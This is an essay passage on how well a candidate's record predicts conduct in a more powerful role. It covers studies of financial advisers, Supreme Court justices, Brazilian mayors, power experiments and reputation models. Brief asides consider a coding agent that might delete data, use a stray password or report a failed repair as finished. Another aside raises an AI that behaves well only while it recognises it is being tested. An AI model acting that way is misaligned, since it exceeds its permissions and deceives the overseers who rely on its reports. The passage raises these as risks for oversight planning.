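The risk with a clean record is about 0.4 percent a year. An offence therefore multiplies the estimated risk by five, while a clean record lowers it by only about a third. Most advisers have clean records, so their risk as a group can't be far below the average. Because offences are rare, the few advisers who have committed one can differ greatly from everyone else.

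A bad record is less informative if most people have one. Egan and colleagues contrast financial advisers with American doctors, more than half of whom face a malpractice case at some point. A single case therefore does little to distinguish a careless doctor from an unlucky one.

The risk of new misconduct also falls with time since an offence. An adviser's chance of new misconduct was 11 percent one year after an offence, about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth. The early figure may be partly due to some schemes leading to complaints in more than one year, but that is unlikely to explain why the risk was still raised nine years later.

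These advisers mostly kept doing the same job, with the same opportunities, so the study is better evidence about repeat misconduct than about role changes. Almost half left their firm within a year of an offence. The version published in 2019 describes how other firms rehire such advisers, which partly undoes the discipline. Those firms tended to employ more past offenders already, so some advisers may have moved to places where misconduct was easier.

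Studies of executives' private lives test whether misconduct carries over between settings that are less alike. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith reported in 2015 that chief executives and finance chiefs with past legal infractions, including minor ones such as traffic offences, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Owning luxury goods did not predict fraud by the executive, but it did predict looser controls and more fraud by other people at the company. Since owning luxury goods breaks no rules, this difference suggests that a willingness to break rules is the part of private conduct that carries over.

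John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used customer data that hackers stole from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. They reported in 2019 that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct. Police officers and financial advisers who used it were also more likely to have committed misconduct at work. Because the data came from a leak, the result does not depend on how closely anyone had watched these people. If an ordinary company has a 2 percent chance of misconduct, doubling that chance still leaves 96 in 100 companies whose executives used the site with none, so a board would be wrong to treat an affair as proof that someone falsifies accounts.

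### Predicting the votes of Supreme Court justices

Records sometimes predict conduct in a new post very well. In 1989 Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover published a study of justices who had joined the US Supreme Court since 1953. They took editorials from four large newspapers, written between each justice's nomination and the Senate's vote to confirm, and classified each relevant paragraph as liberal, moderate or conservative in its description of the nominee. A nominee's score was

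(liberal − conservative) / (liberal + moderate + conservative)

which runs from −1 to 1. The scores correlated at 0.80 with how often the justices later voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases. Since the editorials appeared before the justices took their seats, nobody could have adjusted the scores to fit the votes.

Segal and Cover had an easier task than a board does. They predicted an average over many votes rather than one decision. Nominees had often already written or spoken about the kinds of questions they would decide, and life tenure left them free to vote as they believed. The study also covered fewer than twenty people, and a 1995 follow-up found that such scores worked less well for justices appointed by Presidents Roosevelt and Truman. The votes measure ideology, which has no bearing on whether a justice is honest.

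Even these predictions become less accurate with time. Lee Epstein, Andrew Martin, Kevin Quinn and Segal reported in 2007 that almost every justice since the 1930s had moved to the left or right while in office, some more than once. Harry Blackmun joined the court in 1970 as President Nixon's nominee and at first usually voted with its conservatives. When he retired in 1994, he was one of its most liberal members. A correct reading of his record in 1970 would have predicted his early votes well but his later ones badly.

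### Which parts of a record carry over

A Supreme Court nominee keeps the same political opinions after joining the Court, but a surgeon who moves to another hospital no longer works with the same nurses. For each part of the finance director's record, the board can likewise ask whether she would still have whatever produced it once she became chief executive.

| Part of her record | What probably produced it | What would change |
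| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the books on time | Fixed deadlines and a trained staff | Her successor would do this work |
| Accurate forecasts | Her judgement, her team and a stable market | She would need judgement about acquisitions and people as well |
| No skewed estimates in 11 tempting quarters | Her honesty, the auditors and a chief executive above her | The auditors would stay, but she would have no superior in daily contact |
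| Candour with the board about bad news | Her honesty, and the fact that much of the news concerned other people's mistakes | More of the bad news would be about her own decisions |

The last two rows both concern honesty, but they do not carry over equally well. Honest estimates are good evidence of how she would respond to pressure to adjust the accounts, which a chief executive also faces. They are weaker evidence of whether she would favour a friend in an appointment, just as a child's honesty on a written test was weak evidence of honesty with money.

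The board should therefore look hardest for the few occasions when she has already faced something like the new job. She may have run the company for three months while the chief executive was ill, or had to tell the board that an acquisition she had recommended was failing. Either could be more informative than several more years of accounts delivered on time, but it would be less informative if she already knew the board was considering her for promotion.

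## Estimating the effect of new incentives and greater power

Few candidates have already faced the pressures of the new job, so a board usually has to estimate how those pressures would affect them. People in high office sometimes behave worse than their records suggested, and the right estimate depends on why they do.

### Three explanations for worse conduct in high office

Suppose the finance director becomes chief executive and three years later hides the failure of an acquisition. Perhaps the office changed what paid, because her bonus now depended on the share price and she no longer had a superior who might find out. Perhaps it changed her, and years of deference taught her that rules were for other people. Or perhaps she would always have hidden a failure this large, and the office only revealed it. (Dishonest people may also be keener to seek some offices, but that is a matter of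 who gets the job and not of what the job does.)

The explanations predict different patterns of conduct.

| | Office changes what pays | Office changes the person | Office reveals the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When conduct worsens | As soon as rewards or oversight change | Gradually, with time in office | At the first good opportunity |
| Who behaves worse | Most people with the same incentives | Most holders, even those with good records | Mainly people whom a good test of character would have picked out |
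| After the power ends | Conduct improves | Some bad conduct continues elsewhere | Conduct improves, for lack of opportunity |

The outer two columns overlap because an incentive works only on people willing to respond to it. Which one better explains an act depends on how many people would respond the same way. The bonus is the better explanation for hiding a loss if 90 in 100 executives would do it to protect that bonus, but character is the better explanation if only 5 would.

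The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) finds support both for the view that power changes its holder and for the view that it frees people to express themselves. If power mainly reveals character, the board should look for better evidence of the candidate's character. If power changes people, even a perfect account of her past may not describe her in five years. And if incentives explain most misconduct, the board learns more by studying the post than the candidate.

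A change in the coding agent itself is easier to rule out, because giving a model access to live systems doesn't alter the model. New misconduct would therefore come from the new situation or from tendencies the model already had. An agent that keeps notes between tasks, or whose developer retrains it, could still change.

### Mayors with and without another election ahead

To measure the effect of incentives, researchers need people who do the same job but have different things to gain. Brazilian mayors come close, because they can serve at most two consecutive terms and only those in their first can hope for re-election. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. In one scheme the auditors found, officials in the town of Itapetinga advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline,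 and only a firm that belonged to the mayor's brother bid in time.

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan 2009, published as an article in 2011) found that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent less than mayors who could not, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality.

They interpret this with a model in which some mayors are honest, others are corrupt, and voters can't tell which. Each corrupt mayor gets a chance to take a private benefit r₁ in the first term, but taking it costs the mayor re-election. Corrupt mayors therefore behave well if

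r₁ ≤ δ(μ + E)

Here μ is the average benefit available in a second term, E is the value of holding office for its own sake, and δ is a discount factor below 1. In the second term, a corrupt mayor has nothing to lose and takes whatever is available.

Suppose 70 percent of new mayors are honest, the benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, E is 30 and δ is 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72, so 72 percent of corrupt mayors behave well at first and only 8 percent of all first-term mayors steal. Voters re-elect everyone who behaved well. Second-term mayors are a slightly more honest group (76 percent), but the other 24 percent steal, so the rate of misconduct almost triples even though no one's character has changed.

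Second-term mayors have also won two elections and spent longer in power than first-term mayors, so they might be better at stealing, or power might have corrupted them. Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with mayors who had similar political experience. They also compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won re-election with towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly lost. They concluded that neither ability nor learning on the job explained the gap, which favours incentives as the explanation over a gradual change in the person.

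The gap also depended on outside scrutiny. First-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, corruption was 9 percentage points lower under mayors who could be re-elected.

#### A result that came and went

The original study covered audits from 2003 and 2004. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) extended the data to all 2,197 audits up to 2015, about 185,000 pages of reports, and used the language model GPT-4 to extract the evidence of corruption. GPT-4's estimates of the share of money involved correlated at about 0.45 with those of human coders, whose estimates correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.71.

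Over the whole period the effect was smaller. Audits found some corruption 77 percent of the time overall, and were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any if the mayor was in a first term. There was no statistically significant difference in the number of cases or the share of money involved. In towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost, the estimates were close to zero, but too imprecise to contradict the main result.

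The effect also varied greatly over time. For 2003 and 2004, Dahis and colleagues confirmed the original finding with their own data and with two sets of human codings, so the new method of reading the reports probably did not cause the difference. The effect was near zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015.

They tested four possible reasons for the pattern. Neither tougher competition in the 2000 election nor a growing interest among second-term mayors in higher office explained it. The rapid growth of the Workers' Party, which may have screened its new candidates poorly, could explain part of it, but the evidence was significant in only one dataset. Legal penalties look like a more promising explanation. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk then fell for those elected in 2012. Prosecutors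 can deter a mayor in either term, so the prospect of re-election may have mattered less while prosecutors were active.

That match could be a coincidence, because there are only four terms of office to compare. But it agrees with Ferraz and Finan, who compared places instead of periods and found that the gap was small in towns with a prosecutor.

A forecaster who had used the 27 percent figure in 2005 would have been wrong for eight years. Pooling all the periods only partly solves this problem. Suppose re-election incentives cut corruption by 30 percent in the first term, 0 in the second and third, and 30 percent in the fourth. The average effect is 15 percent, with a standard error of about 9 points, but a forecast for a fifth term has a standard error of about 19 points because the effect varies between terms. No term has had an effect near 15 percent. More audits per term would make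 the estimate for each term more precise but would hardly help to predict the effect in the next one.

A board would learn more by asking what else deters misconduct, because it can't estimate from the Brazilian evidence how much worse a chief executive behaves without a superior. If strong auditors and an active regulator would catch the breaches a superior would have caught, losing the superior may change little.

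### What politicians gain by winning

Indian law requires all candidates, including those who lose, to disclose their assets. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these disclosures to track the wealth of state politicians. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster than those of runners-up. Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner roughly 15 to 25 percent richer than an otherwise similar loser.

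The difference also appeared in close elections. Two candidates separated by a few votes are probably about equally ambitious and honest, so differences in character can't easily explain why the winner got richer, and the cause is more likely something about holding office.

The gains were larger in more corrupt states and for government ministers. An earlier version, *Private Returns to Public Office*, reports that ministers' assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points faster than those of candidates who lost. Ministers control more contracts and permits than ordinary members, so this is consistent with the idea that conduct depends on opportunity. But ambitious, unscrupulous members may also be better at becoming ministers, and comparing near-tied candidates can't rule this out because ministerial posts aren't decided by close elections.

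Politicians can also gain privately through their businesses. Szakonyi's *Businesspeople in Elected Office* compared 2,706 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures. When a director won, the firm's revenue rose by 60 percent and its profitability by 15 percent over the term.

Neither study observed a breach directly. Some of the gains may be legal, such as a salary or better information about where a road will go, and Indian politicians who hid their wealth would not show up in the data. The studies show more clearly that these offices were profitable than how many holders abused them. A board can likewise work out how much a chief executive could gain privately from the post, and by what routes.

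### Larger sums

A new role usually gives an actor access to more money. In most experiments, people don't cheat more when the sums are larger, but these experiments only test sums that researchers can afford.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments on cheating. In 33 studies, researchers randomly assigned people to larger or smaller rewards. Larger rewards increased lying in games where one participant could mislead another about which choice paid better, but had no clear effect when people reported their own coin tosses, die rolls or puzzle scores. Bigger increases in the reward were not associated with bigger increases in lying. The blog Data Colada objects that the experiments are too different to combine meaningfully, even those that all used coin tosses. That criticism seems less damaging to the 33 studies, since each compared people doing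 the same task for different amounts.

Results from sharing games are similar. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept. In an ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies that varied the sum. Dictators gave away a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger, while the share offered in ultimatum games hardly changed.

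#### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would give the wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or police station, say it had been lying in the street, and leave in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

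Employees contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The contact rates there were 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because security cameras and witnesses made little difference to it. People also weren't keeping the cash and returning only the wallet. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98 percent of the money was still there. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, since a wallet with a key was 9 percentage points more likely to be reported than the same wallet without one. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

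Only 18 percent of members of the public and 29 percent of academic economists correctly predicted that Americans would report more wallets as the sum grew. On average, the public expected them to report 73 percent of empty wallets but only 55 percent of those with $94.15, and the economists expected a small decline. A board's intuitions about what tempts people may be no more accurate.

The reporting rate is only one measure of honesty. An employee who keeps a wallet safe at the desk but doesn't send an email counts as not reporting it. When researchers in China also counted the wallets they could recover, they found much more honesty than when they counted emails alone. This difference affects comparisons between countries more than comparisons between amounts of money.

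#### From $94 to $2 million

A $2 million bonus is more than 20,000 times the sum in the fullest wallet, and the pattern could reverse over such a range. For example, suppose the shame of stealing m dollars feels as bad to someone as losing 20√m dollars. That person steals if m is greater than 20√m, which is true of any sum over $400.

| Sum | Shame, in dollars | Shame minus gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
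| $13.45 | 73 | 60 |
| $94.15 | 194 | 100 |
| $400 | 400 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |

Up to $100, this person becomes more reluctant to steal as the sum grows, as people did in the wallet experiments, but above $400 they steal. The formula is invented, but no experiment with sums under $100 could distinguish this person from someone who would never steal.

At least one well-established result for modest sums did not hold for large ones. People in ultimatum games often refuse unfair offers, and earlier studies found that they still did so when the sum was substantially increased. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) used much larger amounts and found that refusals fell towards zero.

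Comparing different people at different stakes may also hide the effect of stakes. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, had 479 Tokyo residents and 162 students play games in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. When the same person faced several stake sizes, cooperation was more common at the lower stakes, whatever the actual amounts. Some people seemed to behave decently when they had the least to lose by it. An executive's career is more like these games than like a single lost wallet, because she meets small and large temptations and can compare them. Her honest expense claims would then be weak evidence that she would be honest in a takeover.

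Oversight also changes the effect of money. Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty (2022), in *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, gave 284 students in Delhi puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, so anyone who reported solving one was lying. Some students earned money for each puzzle they reported solving, and some shredded their answer sheets before reporting. Payment reduced cheating among students who had to leave their sheets behind. Shredding increased the amount of cheating only among paid students. A promotion that brings both more money and less oversight may therefore have a larger effect than studies of either change alone suggest.

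How people behave when small sums are at stake can still help show who is more honest than whom. The Indian nurses who reported suspiciously lucky dice rolls were also absent from work more often. But honesty over small sums can't establish that a person would stay honest whatever the sum. The most useful entries in the finance director's record are from when she had the most to gain relative to her wealth, such as the quarter before she sold shares to buy a house.

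### Giving people real power in an experiment

An experiment can assign positions of power at random, which a study of politicians can't do. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues defined power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. They varied how many followers and how many options students had.

Their first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to pay a group in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A generous option took 10 points from the leader to raise the followers' pay. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and took a total of 60 from the followers. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 more points and took a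 total of 180 from the followers. Points were converted into real money, and leaders earned between about $12 and $21 for roughly 15 minutes.

The table gives the share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option.

| | Three options | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power was assigned at random, so the doubling from 39 to 78 percent can't be due to selfish people seeking power. It is less clear whether power changed the leaders. The fourth option tripled the possible gain, so leaders who used it may simply have responded to a bigger prize. With three followers, the leader's gain and the total harm stayed the same, but each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the selfish choice feel less harmful. They point out that real leaders are often in the same position,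 as when an official steals a fortune from the treasury but takes very little from each taxpayer.

#### Honest leaders who gained power

The second experiment, with 240 students, followed leaders over time. Participants first said what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one, and everyone saw the results. Then 168 of them acted as leaders for 15 rounds. Each began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

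Many leaders broke the standard they had just endorsed. Among leaders who had not recommended the selfish option, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

The estimated chance that a leader would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage was 20 percent before any gain in power. It rose to 25 percent with two more followers, an increase that could be due to chance, and to 39 percent when a more lucrative option became available. For the other leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Most of the increase came when the prize grew, which looks more like a response to incentives than a slow change of character. But ten more rounds in a laboratory could hardly show how years of deference would change a leader.

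Several weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Those who scored higher made fewer selfish choices at the start. But their honesty did not significantly reduce the effect of gaining power. (Testosterone did make a difference, and power had its largest effect on leaders with high levels of it.)

If honest and dishonest leaders get worse by similar amounts, the honest ones may still behave better, so a board would still be right to prefer an honest candidate. But it would be wrong to expect her to behave as well as she did before she gained power. The experiment included only 72 leaders who gained power, so it could also have missed a moderate protective effect.

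Nobody in either experiment could be caught or punished. Bendahan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that later studies add a risk of detection. Their figures are best read as describing young people without oversight. A selfish choice broke a social norm but no law, and the participants had less to lose than a chief executive does.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied power in the same two ways in *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral issues. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way, and leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. The effect on reasoning is some of the more direct evidence that power can change a person, although one session can't show whether the change lasts.

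### When power seems to depend on character

Other research suggests that power makes some people behave better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly.

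In the experiment, some participants wrote about a time when they had power and others wrote about an ordinary day. They all then decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however strong their moral identity was. Of those who wrote about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5.

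If power works this way, holding office mostly reveals the character people already have, and a good measure of character would be very valuable to a board. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, in which honesty gave no detectable protection. But the two studies measured different things, since the honesty questionnaire covers traits such as sincerity and greed, while moral identity concerns how people want to see themselves.

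The studies also differ in what they mean by power. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control over other people's money, while the experiment on moral identity prompted people to remember having power. The second method is a form of social priming, in which a brief cue is supposed to influence later behaviour. Social priming experiments have a poor replication record. Across 70 replications, 12 of the 18 that involved an original author found a significant effect in the expected direction, but none of the 52 by independent teams did.

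Studies of prompts about power have had similar problems. In five experiments with about 600 people, the prompts had little or no effect on golf putting and other tests of skill. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *From Power to Inaction*, an experiment on how power affects people with mixed feelings, and the attempt failed. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to hold either expansive "power poses" or contracted ones. Those in the expansive poses reported feeling more powerful, but the poses did not change their hormones or make them take more risks, contrary to an earlier, smaller study.

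*Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, by Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, reports four experiments in which recalling an experience of having power had weaker or even opposite effects when the experience was hard to remember. Replications might therefore have failed because their participants had little experience of power to recall. But if the effect depends on ease of recall, such experiments are a poor guide to real office, because a chief executive has power over thousands of people whether or not she can easily remember an example.

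The survey of working adults doesn't depend on a prompt, so the failed replications don't undermine its evidence on moral identity. But its participants were not given power at random, and people who feel powerful at work may differ from others in many ways. The experiments with real power over money seem the better basis for a forecast, even though they used small sums and student leaders. They give a board reason to expect somewhat worse conduct from almost anyone who gains discretion without oversight.

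Power doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty, though. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more lying for self-promotion. A finance director who wants the top job may have more reason to exaggerate her achievements now than after she gets it.

### Listing what the new role makes profitable

A board can combine these findings without knowing which explanation is right. It first lists the breaches of trust that would benefit someone in the new post, then notes who would be likely to notice each one, and only then checks the candidate's record for similar situations. In this order, the board is less likely to let a spotless record distract it from temptations the candidate has never faced.

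For the finance director, part of the list might look like this.

| Breach that would pay | Who would notice | What her record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflating profits before she can sell shares | The auditors, and a finance chief she would have chosen | Eleven tempting quarters without a skewed estimate, though with a superior above her |
| Hiding a failed acquisition to keep her post | Division heads who would report to her | One late and expensive software project, which she reported to the board within a week |
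| Buying a friend's company at a high price | The board, if it knew about the friendship | Nothing, since she has never decided on an acquisition |
| Charging private travel to the company | Finance staff, who might be afraid to object | Eight years of honest claims that her superior had to approve |

An empty entry in the last column should count neither for nor against her. To estimate how likely she is to buy a friend's company, the board has only the base rate for comparable chief executives, and it should adjust that rate very little for her honest accounts. The software project deserves more weight than its cost suggests, because she didn't delay the news even though she had something to hide and could have done so.

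The board then has to estimate how much worse her conduct is likely to be. No study provides that number for chief executives. As a check, the board can use the largest difference in the experiments, where the rate of selfish choices rose from 39 to 78 percent, multiplying the odds by about 5.5. If the board thought a certain breach had a 2 percent chance under her present conditions, the same factor would raise it to about 10 percent. Students playing anonymously for a few dollars are a weak basis for this estimate, so the board should also try factors of 1 and 2. If its decision would be the same at 2 percent and at 10, it doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, it should find out more about the entries that matter most, starting with those where the gain is large and the only people who would notice depend on her for their jobs.

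The retailer can make the same list for its agent. It would include deleting data to clear an error, using a password that someone left in a file, and reporting a failed repair as finished, all of which would help the agent complete a task on the live systems. The 300 tasks in which the agent passed up a shortcut are relevant to whether it would use the password. They are much less relevant to whether it would delete data, because until now an engineer has read every change before anything could be lost.

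## Allowing for good conduct meant to win the role

The finance director's 11 tempting quarters are weaker evidence if she spent them hoping to become chief executive. She would have had a reason to report honestly whether or not she is honest, and that reason would disappear once she got the job. (An AI system that recognises tests could likewise behave well only while it is being tested.)

Suppose keeping a position is worth 100 to an opportunist, including any chance of promotion that comes with it. An opportunist who commits a breach gains the amount at stake but always loses the position, so they commit one only when the stake is above 100, whereas a trustworthy actor never commits one.

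| Stake | Opportunist | Trustworthy actor | Likelihood ratio of clean conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Behaves well | Behaves well | 1/1 = 1 |
| 50 | Behaves well | Behaves well | 1/1 = 1 |
| 90 | Behaves well | Behaves well | 1/1 = 1 |
| 200 | Breaches | Behaves well | 1/0, so clean conduct is proof |

If the odds that the actor is trustworthy start at 4 to 1, they are still 4 to 1 after the first three trials, at stakes of 10, 50 and 90, and the chance of a breach at 200 is still 20 percent. An observer who saw good conduct in those trials might well feel reassured by the trend, and any plan to raise the stakes in steps carries this danger.

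In practice nobody knows the opportunist's threshold. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 200. Then 95 percent of opportunists would behave well at a temptation of 10, 75 percent at 50 and 55 percent at 90. Anyone who resists 90 would also have resisted 10 and 50, so the combined likelihood ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and depends only on the largest temptation. Multiplying the three separate ratios would wrongly give about 2.6.

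Weaker oversight lowers the gain needed to tempt an opportunist into a breach. If a breach has only a 50 percent chance of discovery, an opportunist who values the position at 100 expects to lose 50 by breaching, and so will breach for a gain of 90. Honest conduct when a breach would gain 90 would then rule out this opportunist.

### Advisers who tell the truth until it matters

The example leaves out that the other side may expect opportunists and protect itself. *A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Joel Sobel (1985), includes this in a model of advice. It starts from the idea that an adviser of unknown motives can demonstrate reliability only through actions.

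The adviser may be a friend, who shares the decision maker's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. In each round both sides know how much is at stake, but only the adviser knows the facts. The adviser reports them, truthfully or not, and the decision maker acts on the report, finds out whether it was true, and revises the estimate of how likely the adviser is to be a friend. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, whose advice is worthless from then on. An enemy must therefore weigh the gain from lying now against the gain from being believed later.

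A version with two rounds and invented numbers shows how this works. In each round the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and the decision maker chooses a number a between them. The decision maker loses, and an enemy gains,

stake × (a − truth)²

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses the same squared loss for the decision maker in a related game. Suppose the second round has a stake of 100 and the decision maker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser is a friend.

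In the second round an enemy no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it lies. The decision maker knows the report has an 80 percent chance of being true and chooses 0.8 when the adviser reports 1. The lie gains the enemy 100 × 0.8², or 64. An enemy already exposed in the first round would gain only 25, because the decision maker would ignore the report and choose 0.5. Entering the second round with an unchanged reputation is therefore worth 64 − 25 = 39 to an enemy.

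If the decision maker fully believes the first report, an enemy who lies gains the whole first-round stake. The enemy therefore tells the truth whenever that stake is below 39. Between 39 and 125 the enemy lies some of the time, and at 125 or more it always lies.

| First-round stake | How often an enemy tells the truth | Chance of a friend after a true report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 39 | Always | 80% |
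| 75 | 41% of the time | 91% |
| 125 or more | Never | 100% |

The threshold of 39 depends on the stake in the second round. If that stake were 1,000, an enemy would tell the truth in the first round at stakes up to 390. A candidate for a very powerful post has reason to pass up larger temptations than someone with no prospects, so the same clean record is weaker evidence when the prize is bigger.

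Lies aren't always as easy to detect as they are here. In 1992 Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied a version in which even honest advisers are sometimes misinformed, so an enemy can pass off a lie as a mistake. A finance director whose estimate turns out too optimistic can also say it was a mistake.

Concern for reputation can also distort what honest advisers say. In Morris's game the bad adviser always pushes for the same decision, and a good adviser who sincerely favours that decision may advise against it to avoid looking biased. The finance director might keep quiet about a company worth buying because a friend owns it. Her employer would then lose a good deal, even though her silence would look like integrity. Morris finds that watching an adviser's conduct also has benefits, because it makes bad advisers less biased and helps to identify them. Which of these effects is largest depends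 on the circumstances.

### Reputations with an end date

Two papers from 1982 study how long an actor will keep up a costly reputation. Both start from a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the town, so it is worthwhile only if it scares off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the store won't fight. Since everyone knows this, fighting in the second-last town can't scare anyone either, and the same reasoning rules out fighting in every earlier town.

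Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the result changes if rivals even slightly suspect that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then gains by acting as if it does until near the end. In one of their examples, rivals start with a 10 percent suspicion, and an ordinary store would fight every challenge until only four towns are left. Until then, both kinds of store would act alike, so by Bayes' rule the suspicion stays at 10 percent.

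Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions while assuming a different kind of uncertainty. They also found that an actor will give up more for a reputation that it can use for longer and more often.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, adapted the argument to a board that fills a post every year for five years. One candidate is safe and gives the board a benefit of 0.5 a year. The other is more effective but may be hostile. The board gains 1 from a year of loyal service and nothing from a year of hostile service, and it puts the chance that this candidate is loyal at one third. For a single year, it would therefore choose the safe candidate.

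Over five years the board chooses the effective candidate, because even a hostile candidate would serve loyally at first to keep the post. A hostile candidate always serves loyally in the first three years, so the board's estimate that the candidate is loyal stays at one third. In the fourth year a hostile candidate serves loyally half the time, so good conduct is twice as likely from a loyal candidate as from a hostile one (a likelihood ratio of 2), and it raises the estimate to one half. In the fifth year a hostile candidate stops serving loyally.

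The board benefits from the arrangement because it gets at least three years of loyal service whichever kind of candidate it has. But it would be a mistake to treat those years as proof of loyalty and move the candidate to a post from which the board couldn't remove them, because the chance that the candidate is hostile would still be two thirds.

Effort can raise a record of competence in a similar way. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models employers who pay for the ability they infer from past performance, which a worker can improve through effort they don't see. Suppose extra effort adds 3 points. Employers who expect that effort subtract 3 from a score of 13 and infer an ability of 10. If the worker stopped making the effort, he would score 10 and employers would infer an ability of 7, so workers keep making the effort even though it doesn't fool employers. Heinsalu's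 *Corrigendum* (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in Holmstrom's paper and left its results qualitatively the same.

A board can allow for extra effort meant to win a promotion by expecting performance to drop once a candidate has no further promotion to work for. This adjustment changes the ranking of candidates only if some wanted the promotion more than others. The board cannot make the same adjustment for honesty, because an honest finance director and an ambitious opportunist may both have records with no breaches.

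### Judges on the president's short list

Real candidates might not behave as these models predict. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from American judges. US presidents often choose Supreme Court justices from the federal courts of appeals, so each vacancy on the Court gives appellate judges a specific promotion to aim for.

Black and Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, compared how these judges behaved during vacancies and at other times. They counted as contenders the judges on presidents' short lists of possible nominees. A contender might not know about the list but would have had good reason to suspect it. A vacancy lasted from the announcement that a justice was leaving until someone filled the seat. In a summary for SCOTUSblog, Black and Owens give these predicted probabilities for contenders:

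| | No vacancy | Vacancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting for the president's ideological position | 42% | 51% |
| Voting for the US government when it is a party | 27% | 54% |
| Writing a dissent | 8% | 18% |

They argue that dissents fit the pattern because a judge who writes alone can show the president's staff his or her views without compromise. Judges who never made a short list showed none of these changes.

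The study compares contenders' votes at different times, so it wouldn't find this result merely because contenders had always been more ideological than their colleagues. The other judges' behaviour stayed steady, which makes it unlikely that vacancies coincide with a different mix of cases across the courts. The design can't rule out a change that affected only contenders. Also, if the president's staff added judges to the list because they had liked their votes during a vacancy, some of the pattern would appear even if no judge had changed on purpose.

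The figures also don't establish a motive or show what the successful contenders did after promotion. A judge who leans towards the government in a close case may be choosing between two defensible rulings, which is far from a breach of duty. The study does support a warning about timing, because a president who read only the votes cast during a vacancy would expect a typical contender to side with the government twice as often as that judge normally does.

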